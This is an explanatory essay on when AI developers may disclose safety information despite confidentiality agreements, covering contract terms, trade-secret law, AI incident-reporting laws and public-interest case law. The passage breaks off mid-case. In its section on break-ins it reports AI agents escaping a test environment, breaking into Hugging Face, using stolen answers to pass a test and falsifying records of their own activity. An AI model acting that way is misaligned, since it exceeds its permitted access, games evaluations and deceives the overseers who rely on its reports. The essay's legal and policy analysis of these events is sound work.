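# When AI developers should make safety information public despite business confidentiality

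## What businesses keep secret for one another in AI

An AI company may learn from one customer's confidential records that its model gives dangerous medical advice. Meanwhile, other customers may keep offering the same model to patients who don't know about the agreement that keeps those records secret.

The conflict arises from how companies sell AI. A developer, a company that trains an AI model and supplies it to others, reaches many users only through deployers, which are businesses such as hospitals, banks and software firms that build the model into their own products. The model often runs on servers that the developer owns or rents, and the deployer's software exchanges text with it over the internet, so much of the deployer's business passes through those servers. The developer also relies on suppliers and gives outsiders early access to models for testing. In most of these dealings,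 the companies promise each other secrecy. Business-to-business confidentiality is a duty of secrecy that one company owes another, usually by contract, and the developer's partner in such a contract is its counterparty.

The patients are not parties to that promise. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and Google (2026), which develops the Gemini models, both state in their standard business contracts that outsiders generally gain no rights under them.

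### Who owes secrecy to whom

The duties run in both directions, and their content differs a good deal from one counterparty to the next. Typically they cover the following.

| Counterparty | What the developer keeps quiet | What the counterparty keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Prompts, the model's answers, sometimes the deployer's identity | Unreleased features, security audit reports, negotiated prices |
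| Cloud supplier | Prices, capacity, details of the supplier's security | Stored models and data, the scale of the developer's use |
| Supplier of data or labor | The data itself, its price and origin | What the developer is training its models to do |
| Security partner | Unfixed flaws in the partner's products | Unfixed flaws in the developer's models and systems |
| Outside evaluator | Unpublished test questions and methods | Unreleased models, test results, details of safeguards |

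An outside evaluator is an independent firm or institute that tests a developer's models under an agreement with that developer. Unlike in an ordinary sales contract, both sides usually expect to publish something eventually, and they negotiate what to publish and when. The same is true of agreements with security partners.

Some companies both supply and compete with other AI developers. Google, for example, sells computing as well as models, so a rival developer can be its cloud customer. Companies can also agree to secrecy before they make a deal. Google has a standard non-disclosure agreement for companies that are only considering a transaction with it. Subcontractors can be bound too. In its *Professional services security measures*, OpenAI requires them to apply its safeguards to every system and person handling confidential data.

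### The standard clauses

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern business use of its Claude models, are typical. Information is confidential if a party labels it confidential or if the recipient would reasonably understand that it is. Everything that a customer or its users enter and that the model returns is automatically the customer's confidential information. The recipient may use confidential information only to carry out the contract, and may share it only with employees, agents and advisors who need it and are bound by the same duty of secrecy. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 and Google's cloud terms have nearly the same rules.

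Confidentiality terms usually protect unreleased products too, for the developer's benefit. xAI, which develops the Grok models, offers test features to business customers on condition that they treat them as xAI's confidential information. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) do not label beta services confidential, so their secrecy depends on the general definition of confidential information. A customer may ask OpenAI once a year for its latest independent security audit reports, but these remain OpenAI's confidential information, so a customer who finds something worrying in one cannot freely publish it.

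AI developers differ most on whether they may name their customers. Anthropic may publicly identify a business as its customer unless the business opts out. Google may use customers' names in promotional material, but either side needs the other's consent for a press release or blog post about the customer's use of the service. OpenAI's agreement bars both parties from making any public statement about the relationship without written permission. If a deployer's chatbot harms somebody, OpenAI would need the deployer's permission even to confirm that the chatbot used its model.

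All three companies exempt information from these duties if it becomes public through no fault of the recipient, or if the recipient gets it legitimately from somebody else or develops it independently. OpenAI also exempts information that the recipient already had. These exemptions matter for safety because they let developers disclose some faults. Once a user has posted a chatbot's dangerous answer, the developer may discuss that answer, but not the unpublished logs around it. A developer that finds the same fault in its own tests may publish its finding, but only if the tests were independent. If engineers ran them only because they learned where to look from a customer's confidential complaint, the customer can object that they used its information.

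The other standard exception allows disclosure that the law requires, under certain conditions. Anthropic's terms require the recipient to notify the other party promptly, unless a law expressly forbids it, and to cooperate fully with that party's efforts to prevent or narrow the disclosure. OpenAI asks for reasonable efforts to give notice beforehand. In the version of its agreement for US federal agencies, approved in April 2026, OpenAI accepts that freedom-of-information law may force an agency to release material that OpenAI calls confidential, but the agency must first give it a chance to object. Google's terms are unusual in letting the recipient skip the notice if it decides that giving it could lead to "death or serious physical harm to an individual". This is a small concession to safety, because it removes only the duty to notify, and disclosure still requires a legal demand for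 the information.

Of the three sets of terms, only OpenAI's has anything close to a safety exception in the clauses that bear on disclosure. After suspending or terminating a customer's access, OpenAI may share information about "Abusive Customer Content" where this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or "any third party from harm". OpenAI kept the provision in its federal agreement. Abusive content means inputs or outputs that break the contract's restrictions on use, so the provision covers a customer plotting fraud but not a clinic that follows every rule and discovers a serious fault in the model, even though the clinic's logs are the ones that would help other patients. The confidentiality sections of Anthropic's and Google's terms have no equivalent.

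Other provisions set how long the duty of confidentiality lasts and the consequences of breaching it. Anthropic's terms extend the duty beyond the end of the contract and require each side to destroy the other's confidential information on request, except for backups and anything the law requires it to keep. In principle, a customer could ask for the deletion of logs that record a failure. Under OpenAI's agreement, the parties accept in advance that a breach would cause substantial harm that money alone could not repair, which helps the injured side ask a court to block publication. The same agreement caps most liability at the last twelve months' payments but lifts the cap for willful misconduct. An arbitrator might well treat a deliberate safety warning as willful misconduct, in which case a developer would risk greater liability by publishing a file to warn the public than by leaking it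 through carelessness.

### Trade secrets and other kinds of secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In the United States Code, *§1839. Definitions* (2021) covers financial, scientific, technical and other business information if the owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it and it has independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) has a similar test and treats information as secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it or have ready access to it.

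Much of what a developer keeps confidential would fail these tests. Suppose a company runs a tax-advice chatbot. The instructions it has spent months refining are plausibly a trade secret, since a rival could copy them and skip that work. A user's question about office hours is not a trade secret, but the contract makes both confidential because both are customer content. A list of the chatbot's wrong answers is harder to classify, because it might save a rival real testing effort or might only embarrass the company.

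Whether information counts as a trade secret affects who can be held liable for disclosing it. A contract binds the companies that signed it, but trade-secret law can also apply to others. According to the summary of the EU directive on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, breaking a contractual duty to limit the use of a trade secret is unlawful. It is also unlawful for someone who later obtains the secret to disclose it if they knew, or ought to have known, that it came from someone disclosing it unlawfully. A developer that publishes a customer's instructions could therefore face a trade-secret claim as well as a contract claim, and another company that knowingly passes them on could face a trade-secret claim even if it signed no contract.

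Files that contain business secrets often also contain three other kinds of information, which follow different rules. Personal data is covered by privacy law, which protects the people the data describes, and two companies cannot waive that protection by agreement between themselves. A good reason to override a hospital's commercial confidentiality therefore does not justify publishing a patient's name. OpenAI covers personal data in a separate contract, its *Data processing addendum*. Classified information is secret because a government has decided so, and a customer's consent does not make it publishable. Some technical details, such as working instructions for breaking into a widely used program, are dangerous to publish no matter who owns them, and they may not be anyone's trade secret.

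### Whose secret it is

Consent settles many cases without any need to weigh the public interest. Under the United States Code, disclosing a trade secret is misappropriation (wrongful taking or use) only if the owner has not given express or implied consent. A developer can therefore disclose a weakness in its own model and release an evaluator or customer from a promise to keep it secret, but it cannot waive the other party's right to secrecy. When a developer cites confidentiality, it matters whose secret it is. If the secret is its own, the contract does not prevent disclosure, and the developer is choosing to withhold the information.

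A developer's own information is often mixed with its customer's. A report on a failure might contain the model's version number, the customer's instructions, a transcript and the name of the product. Only the version number is the developer's to publish. The developer may be able to remove the customer's material and still give a useful warning, for example that a certain version of the model miscalculates children's doses. The customer could still complain, because the standard clauses restrict how the developer uses confidential information as well as whom it tells, and writing a public warning is not obviously part of performing the contract. A secret can also have more than one owner, since the statutory definition includes anyone with a rightful license in it, so one company's consent may not be enough.

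### The case for confidentiality

Much of this confidentiality helps safety by encouraging customers to report faults. Suppose a bank discovers that customers can talk its AI assistant into revealing other people's account details. To get the fault repaired, the bank has to send the developer transcripts, a description of its systems and an implicit admission of the problem. It will do that the same day if it trusts the developer to keep the report private. If it expects press coverage, its lawyers will want to review the report first, and the developer will receive it late and with little detail, or not at all. The fault then stays in the model for everybody. Other customers also see what happened to the bank and become less willing to report problems themselves. Anyone who argues for publishing a particular finding therefore has to weigh the later reports that publication would discourage.

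Secrecy also lets businesses earn a return on work that competitors could otherwise copy for free. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Trade Secrets* describes trade secrets as increasingly the most valuable intangible assets of American firms, and puts the firms' losses from theft at billions of dollars a year. The European Parliament's summary of the EU directive lists trade secrets among the forms of protection for know-how that businesses, including small and medium-sized ones, use most. In AI, for example, an evaluator's private test questions take effort to write and lose most of their value once developers can train on them. The American loss figures show that secrets are worth a great deal, but they concern theft by employees, competitors and foreign governments, so they don't show that a safety warning would cause losses anywhere near that large.

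Early findings are also often wrong. When a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the cause may be the model, an outdated drug table that the deployer attached to it, or a contrived prompt that no patient would type. A developer that publishes on the first day may blame the wrong company and lead clinics to switch off a tool that was working, and the correction will reach fewer people than the alarm did. Waiting also keeps the choice open, because a published secret can't be made secret again. This is a strong argument for checking first, but it weakens with each day that the checking takes while patients are still using the chatbot.

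### Permission and duty

Arguments for disclosure can support either a permission or a duty to disclose. A permission lets a developer disclose information without penalty or stay silent, while a duty requires it to disclose even if it would rather not. A permission therefore helps a developer that wants to warn people but fears a lawsuit, but it doesn't make a developer disclose information it would rather keep secret.

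The EU directive allows for both permissions and duties to disclose trade secrets. Courts must dismiss a trade-secret claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest. The directive also leaves intact any European or national rule that requires holders of trade secrets to disclose them to the public or to authorities for reasons of public interest, but it does not create such duties itself. The United States has a narrower permission. Under a statute reproduced by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, an individual is immune from trade-secret liability for telling a government official or an attorney, in confidence, about a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover telling the public, or reporting a dangerous flaw that breaks no law.

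Neither permission clearly defeats a contract claim. The European one blocks the remedies that the directive itself provides, and the American one gives immunity under trade-secret law. The contracts have a standard exception for disclosure that the law *requires*, so a developer with a legal duty to report a danger can rely on that exception and tell its customer so. A developer that the law merely allows to report the same danger cannot rely on it, and may have to choose between keeping its promise and giving the warning.

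## Which information counts as safety-critical

The standard contracts allow disclosure that the law requires, so laws that require developers to report dangers are a natural source for a definition of safety-critical information. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad American requirement to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, and the EU's AI Act includes a reporting rule.

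### The state laws

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, applies to companies that train a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A less computing-intensive model falls outside the reporting duty however capable it is. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

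- Somebody accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its answers) without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

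Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a model is likely to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as theft or assault.

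The developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, so the developer does not have to report an imminent danger that fits none of the four descriptions.

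The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat the four descriptions almost word for word. They differ from California's law mainly in the reporting deadline and when it starts to run. Both require developers to report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California's law, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes it, requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. New York and Illinois keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life.

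New York's reporting rule takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, gives the same date for Illinois's SB 315. The enacted Illinois text sets a 2028 date for published safety frameworks and independent audits, but its section on incident reports contains no such delay. One sentence in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could be read to mean that incident reporting also starts in 2028.

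### The EU's serious incident

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition covers incidents with a single victim and does not depend on how the AI behaved.

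A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission has approved and OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it, and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

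### Four cases

The differences are easier to see when each definition is applied to the same four hypothetical cases. In the first, a clinic's chatbot miscalculates a dose and a child ends up in the hospital. In the second, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) breaks into another company's systems without hurting anybody. In the third, a developer's tests show that its model can give expert help in making a biological weapon. In the fourth, a bank's AI agent sends $40 million of customers' money to the wrong accounts.

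| Case | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Child injured by a wrong dose | Not reportable | Reportable if the harm is serious, within 15 days |
| Break-in that hurts nobody | Probably not reportable | Disputed; five days if it counts |
| Dangerous capability found in testing | Not reportable as an incident | Not reportable as an incident |
| $40 million sent to the wrong accounts | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |

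The injured child is the most surprising entry. A wrong dose involves no stolen weights, loss of control or deception of the developer. It is also not a catastrophic risk, even if the same fault injures a hundred children, because miscalculating a dose is not help with a weapon, a cyberattack, a crime or an escape from control. The state laws address extreme risks and leave ordinary product failures to other law. The EU definition does cover the child's injury if the model is powerful enough for the reporting duty to apply.

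Neither system treats the weapons finding as an incident. Under the state laws, it doesn't qualify because nobody has suffered harm and a model that answers a tester's questions has not deceived its developer. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* observes that EU lawmakers defined a serious incident as a risk that has already materialized, although other EU digital laws use the word "event" for a situation that might lead to an incident. Outsiders may still learn of the finding through SB 53, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, and to send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public might therefore learn of the capability when the model is released, but might never learn of it if the developer keeps the model for its own use.

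The bank's loss falls far short of a billion dollars, and an honest mistake with other people's money probably would not count as theft. The California and New York laws and the engrossed Illinois bill also exclude falls in share value, so a developer could lose much of its market value after a scandal without any of that loss counting as damage. In the EU, the answer depends on whether lost money is harm to property, and the prevailing reading seems to limit property to physical things. A different American rule might apply if a hacker had taken the money. Merken and Scarcella note that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. But a loss that ruins a few hundred customers may be immaterial to a large bank's investors.

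### Break-ins that hurt nobody

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the three state laws may not have required OpenAI to report the breach even if all of them had been in force. The breach caused no deaths or injuries and only limited financial loss, so it could have qualified only under the category for deceiving the developer, which has three conditions that must all be met.

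Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the models had used deception. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers to pass a test, but they may have tried everything that worked, without hiding it. It later emerged that some of the agents had falsified records of their own activity, which makes deception more plausible. The behavior must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it. This condition was arguably met too, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in with limited losses is far less severe than 50 deaths, and most advances in AI capability increase the possible damage to some degree.

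Later break-ins did not settle the matter. On November 30, 2026, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout so far had clearly met the state definition, though a court might read the deception category broadly enough to cover one. But a developer needs to know its duty before it decides whether to disclose something in a customer's confidential logs. If the contract permits only disclosures the law requires, a developer that is unsure of its duty can't be sure the contract protects it. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois don't help, because a 72-hour deadline doesn't apply to an event outside the definition.

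In Europe, the argument is also about which incidents the law covers. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, doubt that the Act's wording required it to. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, nobody has identified a serious enough infringement of fundamental rights, and the breach caused no physical damage. They explain that the problem arose because lawmakers wrote the definition of a reportable incident for AI systems, meaning finished products, and then reused it for the models inside them without adapting it.

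Under the Commission's guidelines, however, serious incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as cyberattacks and a model's copying of its own weights out of a secure environment. Bastians and Herbosch reason that if a model can exfiltrate itself, the rule must cover breaches in which the model is the attacker as well as those in which it is the target. The code of practice also treats cyber offenses by models as a risk that developers must manage. A narrow reading would defeat the purpose of reporting, which is to keep the AI Office informed of dangers it could not otherwise see. Bastians and Herbosch make a good case for what the rule ought to mean, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court, and a court could hold the Commission to the wording of the Act.

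It is also uncertain how far the Act covers models that a developer has not released. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to MLex (2026), this exemption does not cover real-world testing, and it is unclear whether it still applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test into real systems. An unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly during the incident, also took part, and Bastians and Herbosch think that its involvement brought the whole incident within the Act. On a strict reading, an attack by unreleased models alone could go unreported.

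Practice has been no more consistent than the law. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv, in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, that OpenAI had filed no formal report after its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the AI Office has since sent both companies requests for information about two break-ins, because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The requests show that the office considers such incidents within its remit, but they do not settle whether a harmless break-in is a serious incident. Some misbehavior would fall outside even a broad reading of the code. The Next Web concluded that an episode in which OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki fit none of the code's categories cleanly, because there was no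 evident security breach and no measurable harm.

### Actual harm or likely harm

Most of these gaps exist because the definitions, apart from the deception category and the Commission's broader reading, apply only after someone or something has been harmed. This limit has advantages. An injury is easier to establish than a probability of injury, and a developer that must report only injuries can tell its customers in advance, fairly precisely, when it will have to disclose their information.

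The drawback is that the report arrives after the harm it might have prevented. Arnold and Llerena add that governments would learn little new from a law confined to mass deaths and enormous damage. They also see a circularity in the deception category. Reports are supposed to prompt investigations, but it may take an investigation to find out whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk of catastrophe. If a developer must establish this before reporting, the least understood incidents are the most likely to stay private.

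However, a threshold of likely harm tends to produce false alarms. Large developers see many strange outputs, most of which cause no harm. If developers had to report each one, officials could not read all the reports and would miss the serious ones. Users who hear repeated warnings about harmless faults learn to ignore warnings. Developers also have an incentive to look less carefully for risks. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that SB 53 requires large developers to submit summaries only of the internal-use risk assessments they choose to carry out, so a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly.

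A rule can apply before harm occurs without requiring anyone to estimate a probability. LawAI has proposed amendments to SB 53 that would make certain observable events reportable whether or not harm follows. These events include break-ins that reach unreleased weights, models getting around limits set by their developers, cyberattacks that a model carries out on its own, and disruption of critical infrastructure. Whether an agent left its test environment, for example, is a question of fact. A report that it did is accurate even if the agent then did nothing, so the report isn't a false alarm in the usual sense. To discourage developers from choosing not to look for incidents, LawAI would also require them to maintain reasonable detection procedures.

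Such a list works well for break-ins and stolen weights, but less well for a fault in dosage calculations or an unexpected test result. LawAI would cover other cases by requiring developers to report near misses and anything they themselves consider material to public safety, public health or national security. This avoids punishing a developer for failing to foresee a danger. But it depends heavily on candor, since a developer that would rather not report can avoid forming an opinion, or at least avoid writing one down.

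The harm from a false alarm also depends on how much a report demands and who receives it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a full report would hinder the repair, the law could require a simple notice first and the details later, and that companies could sometimes anonymize and combine reports. They would keep the narrower definitions for more burdensome disclosures. Under the EU code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Bastians and Herbosch raise the possibility of also giving those who report protection from sanctions, as aviation does. With protections like these, a mistaken report to an agency takes up little more than some staff time. A mistaken public warning does much more harm because it may lead clinics to switch off a working tool.

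A threshold of likely harm seems right for confidential reports to authorities, while a general announcement should require stronger evidence. How strong should depend on how bad the harm would be and how easily people could guard against it. Suppose that, based on a clinic's logs, there is a one-in-five chance that a model miscalculates children's doses. If the suspicion is wrong, other clinics that are warned will spend a few days checking doses by hand. If it is right and nobody warns them, children will receive wrong doses until one falls ill and somebody traces the cause. A one-in-five chance is more than enough to justify this warning, but it would be poor grounds for telling every hospital in the country to shut down its computer systems, because a shutdown could also hurt patients.

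### A broader definition

The legal categories are therefore too narrow to define what may deserve disclosure despite a promise of secrecy. Safety-critical information is better understood as information that people outside the agreement need in order to avoid, reduce or judge a risk of serious harm. A clinic can avoid the dosage fault by switching to another model, or reduce the danger by having a nurse check each dose. A regulator may be able to do neither, but still needs to judge whether the fault is widespread.

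All four test cases can produce information of this kind. Other platforms need to know that agents have learned to break out of test environments, governments need to know that a model can help make a biological weapon, and the bank's customers need to check their accounts. The definition excludes faults that are merely embarrassing and details that wouldn't change anyone's decision. It doesn't settle whether disclosure is justified, since a warning may be premature or useful only to a few people.

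Information can be safety-critical because it helps outsiders judge a risk, even if it wouldn't help them stop an attack. After the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that outsiders needed answered to tell how worried to be, including how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions put the models under strong pressure to cheat, and how long OpenAI took to notice. The answers would not have helped another company block the attack that week, but they would show whether the breach came from one badly built test environment or from a problem that other developers share. Most of that information belongs to the developer, so its duties to other businesses are seldom a good reason to withhold it.

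### The parts of a warning

A single file can contain both information the public urgently needs and information that would do damage if released, so deciding whether to publish an incident as a whole is too crude. Suppose a bank's customers can talk its AI assistant into revealing other people's account details because of a weakness in the developer's model. The bank's confidential report to the developer has six parts, and the reasons for and against disclosure differ for each.

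| Part | In the bank's report | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the hazard | This version of the model can reveal one person's records to another | Disclose |
| Who is exposed | Customers of any business that lets this version look up their records | Disclose by category |
| How to protect oneself | Turn off record look-ups, or have separate software check who is asking | Disclose, unless the advice gives the attack away |
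| Technical detail an attacker could use | The exact wording that gets past the safeguards | Restrict to those who can repair or test the model |
| Commercial method | The bank's instructions to the model and the design of its software | Keep secret |
| Counterparty's name | The bank's identity | Keep secret unless people need it to protect themselves |

The first three parts contain most of what a warning needs, and seldom include much that a competitor could use. Yet the state laws require only a little of this in incident reports. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A developer could comply without identifying who else is exposed or suggesting what they should do.

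Technical details need the most care when someone could exploit them. Publishing the wording that unlocks the bank's records would help thieves before other businesses could react. The question that makes a chatbot miscalculate a child's dose is safer to publish, because few people have any reason to exploit it and a clinic can use it to check its own system. The state laws make a related distinction by letting developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

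Other businesses can protect their customers without seeing the bank's instructions to the model. But sometimes a commercial method is the hazard. If the assistant reveals records only because the bank told it to trust anyone who gives an account number, a useful warning has to mention that practice. The warning can usually be general ("do not treat an account number as proof of identity") and leave out the bank's text.

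The bank's name matters most when the fault is confined to its own product. If the fault is in the model, naming the bank adds little to a warning about the model and punishes the one company that reported the problem. But if only this bank's assistant leaks records, its customers can't protect themselves unless they know which bank it is, and the developer can't tell people who is exposed without naming the bank. A warning can also identify a company without naming it. If only one company sells an assistant for cattle breeders, a warning about that kind of assistant may reveal who makes it. The developer then has to describe the exposed group more broadly, which may worry people who are safe, or accept that a precise warning will reveal its customer.

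## When a promise of secrecy stops binding

A developer may be free to give a safety warning even if its contract makes no exception for one. Courts in several countries refuse to enforce a promise of secrecy when the public's interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in confidentiality, a rule lawyers call the public-interest exception. The exception permits disclosure but does not require it. It is hard to rely on because a company usually learns whether it qualifies only after the other party to the contract has sued.

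### From fraud to danger

English judges first allowed such disclosures in order to expose fraud. In *Gartside v Outram* (1856), a business tried to stop a former employee from revealing what he had learned there. He alleged that it had dealt dishonestly, and the court made the business answer questions about those dealings. The judge, Wood, held that there is "no confidence as to the disclosure of iniquity", which means nobody can tell an employee about a fraud and then hold him to silence. On this view, a court has no competing interests to weigh, because a promise to hide a fraud is never binding.

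At first, the rule did not cover every wrong, as the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, explained in a 1981 report on breach of confidence. In *Weld-Blundell v Stephens* (1919), a client had sent his accountant a libelous letter, and the accountant carelessly let it reach the people it libeled. The client sued, and the courts held that the libel did not excuse the disclosure. Lord Justice Warrington gave the example of a man who admits to his agent that he has trespassed on somebody's land, and saw no reason of public policy to let the agent tell the landowner. The House of Lords agreed, although Viscount Finlay added that danger to the state or a public duty might override the duty to a client.

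By 1967, judges had become more willing to excuse disclosure. In *Initial Services Ltd v Putterill*, a sales manager left a laundry company and gave its documents to a newspaper. He said that the company belonged to an unregistered price-fixing agreement and had blamed a new tax for price increases that would bring it substantial extra profits. The Court of Appeal allowed him to argue that the public interest justified the disclosure. Lord Denning thought the exception covered any misconduct that ought to be disclosed, provided the information went to somebody with a proper interest in receiving it. For a crime, that would normally be the police and only sometimes the press. In two later cases that the Law Commission discusses, Denning called iniquity just one example of a good reason to break a confidence, and suggested that dangerous material could be another.

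The Court of Appeal extended the exception beyond wrongdoing in *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans*, heard in March 1984 and reported in 1985. Lion made the Intoximeter 3000, which police used to measure alcohol in drivers' breath. Two former employees took four internal documents to the press. The documents indicated faults that could have led to the wrongful conviction of a significant number of motorists. Lion sued the employees and Express Newspapers for breach of confidence and copyright, and obtained an injunction against publication until trial.

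Everyone accepted that the documents were confidential and that the employees had taken them unlawfully. Nobody accused Lion of serious misconduct, and Lion argued that there could be no exception without it. The court disagreed and allowed publication. Lord Justice Griffiths explained that most earlier cases had involved disgraceful or criminal behavior because that is usually what makes disclosure worthwhile, but he saw "no sensible reason" to make it a requirement. Lord Justice Stephenson described the case as a conflict between the public interest in protecting confidences and the public interest in learning about matters of real public concern. He acknowledged that there was no proof that the machine had caused a single wrongful conviction, but a serious question about something that affected the liberty of an unknown number of people was enough to justify publication.

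This reasoning applies to many AI faults. A clinic whose chatbot miscalculates doses may have done nothing wrong, and the developer may not yet know whether the fault has hurt anyone. Under *Gartside*, either circumstance would leave little room for disclosure. Under *Lion*, the developer could argue that a serious risk to patients outweighs the clinic's interest in secrecy. But the Court of Appeal was deciding only whether to block publication before trial, so *Lion* doesn't establish that someone who discloses such a risk will owe no damages.

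What happened to the Intoximeter helps test the court's decision. Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, reports that the Home Office minister Douglas Hurd defended the machine on March 26. Government scientists had compared breath and blood results in 620 cases and found no inaccurate machine. But Hurd conceded that recent publicity, some of it about a faulty machine in Carlisle, had damaged public confidence. For six months he offered drivers with high readings a blood or urine test, which the law gave only to drivers with readings near the limit. According to Hansard (1984), he later estimated that 2,500 to 3,000 cases involving Intoximeter evidence might reach the courts before the offer began.

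The longer study found a fault that sometimes made the machine underestimate alcohol, the opposite of what people had feared. The fault, which involved a detector, may have let some guilty drivers escape prosecution, but no innocent driver faced it (Hansard, 1985). The government arranged to modify the machines. The court could not have known this in March 1984, and if permission to disclose had depended on the final answer, it would have come more than a year too late. Allowing disclosure on the basis of a serious question will sometimes protect a false alarm. In this case, it led to some extra blood tests and a loss of confidence in a machine that was mostly sound.

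### What interests the public

Stephenson also warned that the public is interested in many private matters that are none of its concern, and that newspapers profit from publishing them. The Law Commission makes the same distinction between information that is "of public interest" and information whose disclosure is "in the public interest". Millions of people would read a politician's late-night conversations with a chatbot, but almost none of them would be safer for it. A table showing which version of a model confuses milligrams with micrograms could save a child's life even if only a few hundred people, most of them pharmacists, read it.

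Even a subject of great public importance doesn't justify every disclosure about it. The Law Commission describes a case about thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. The manufacturer had to hand over documents to people who were suing it, and their expert passed information from those documents to the publisher of *The Sunday Times*. The judge accepted that thalidomide was a matter of public interest but still blocked publication. Litigation depends on each side handing over documents it would rather keep private, and he was not persuaded that publication would benefit the public more than protecting that process would. The same concern applies to the frank reports of failures that customers send to a developer.

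*Schering Chemicals v Falkman* (1981) is even less encouraging for anyone who learns about a danger while working for the company. Schering made Primodos, a hormonal pregnancy test that people suspected of harming unborn children. David Elstein helped train the company's executives to handle the media, then made a television documentary about the drug. Two of the three judges blocked the film. Although the information Schering had given him was already public, he had accepted it in confidence and would be using it to create the bad publicity Schering wanted to avoid. Lord Denning dissented, arguing that the public interest in the drug far outweighed the company's interest in preventing discussion.

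*Schering* and *Lion* were probably decided differently because only in *Lion* would silence have kept information from the public. In *Schering*, Lord Justice Templeman pointed out that any other journalist could still make a film about Primodos, so stopping Elstein concealed no fact. The Intoximeter documents in *Lion* contained information that people could not get elsewhere. A developer therefore has a much better case for disclosing a customer's information when nobody else can give the warning. If the developer can reproduce the fault with its own tests and publish those, a court may well doubt that it needed to disclose the customer's file.

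### Promises that American courts will not enforce

American courts usually address the same question through contract law. They ask whether enforcing a particular promise would conflict with public policy, meaning an interest that society has already expressed, most clearly in its statutes. If it would, they refuse to enforce the promise.

The Tenth Circuit's *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Company* (1972) is especially relevant because it concerns a promise between businesses. Charles Lachman and his partners held an oil and gas lease in Oklahoma. In April 1967 they hired Sperry-Sun to check whether their well ran straight down, under a contract that forbade it to tell any third party about the survey or the well. Sperry-Sun found that below about 6,800 feet the well had drifted under the neighboring tract and was producing oil and gas that belonged to somebody else. Sperry-Sun's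 employees later told the owners, who sued, won the proceeds of everything the well had produced, and forced Lachman's group to plug it back to the boundary. The group then sued Sperry-Sun for breaking its promise.

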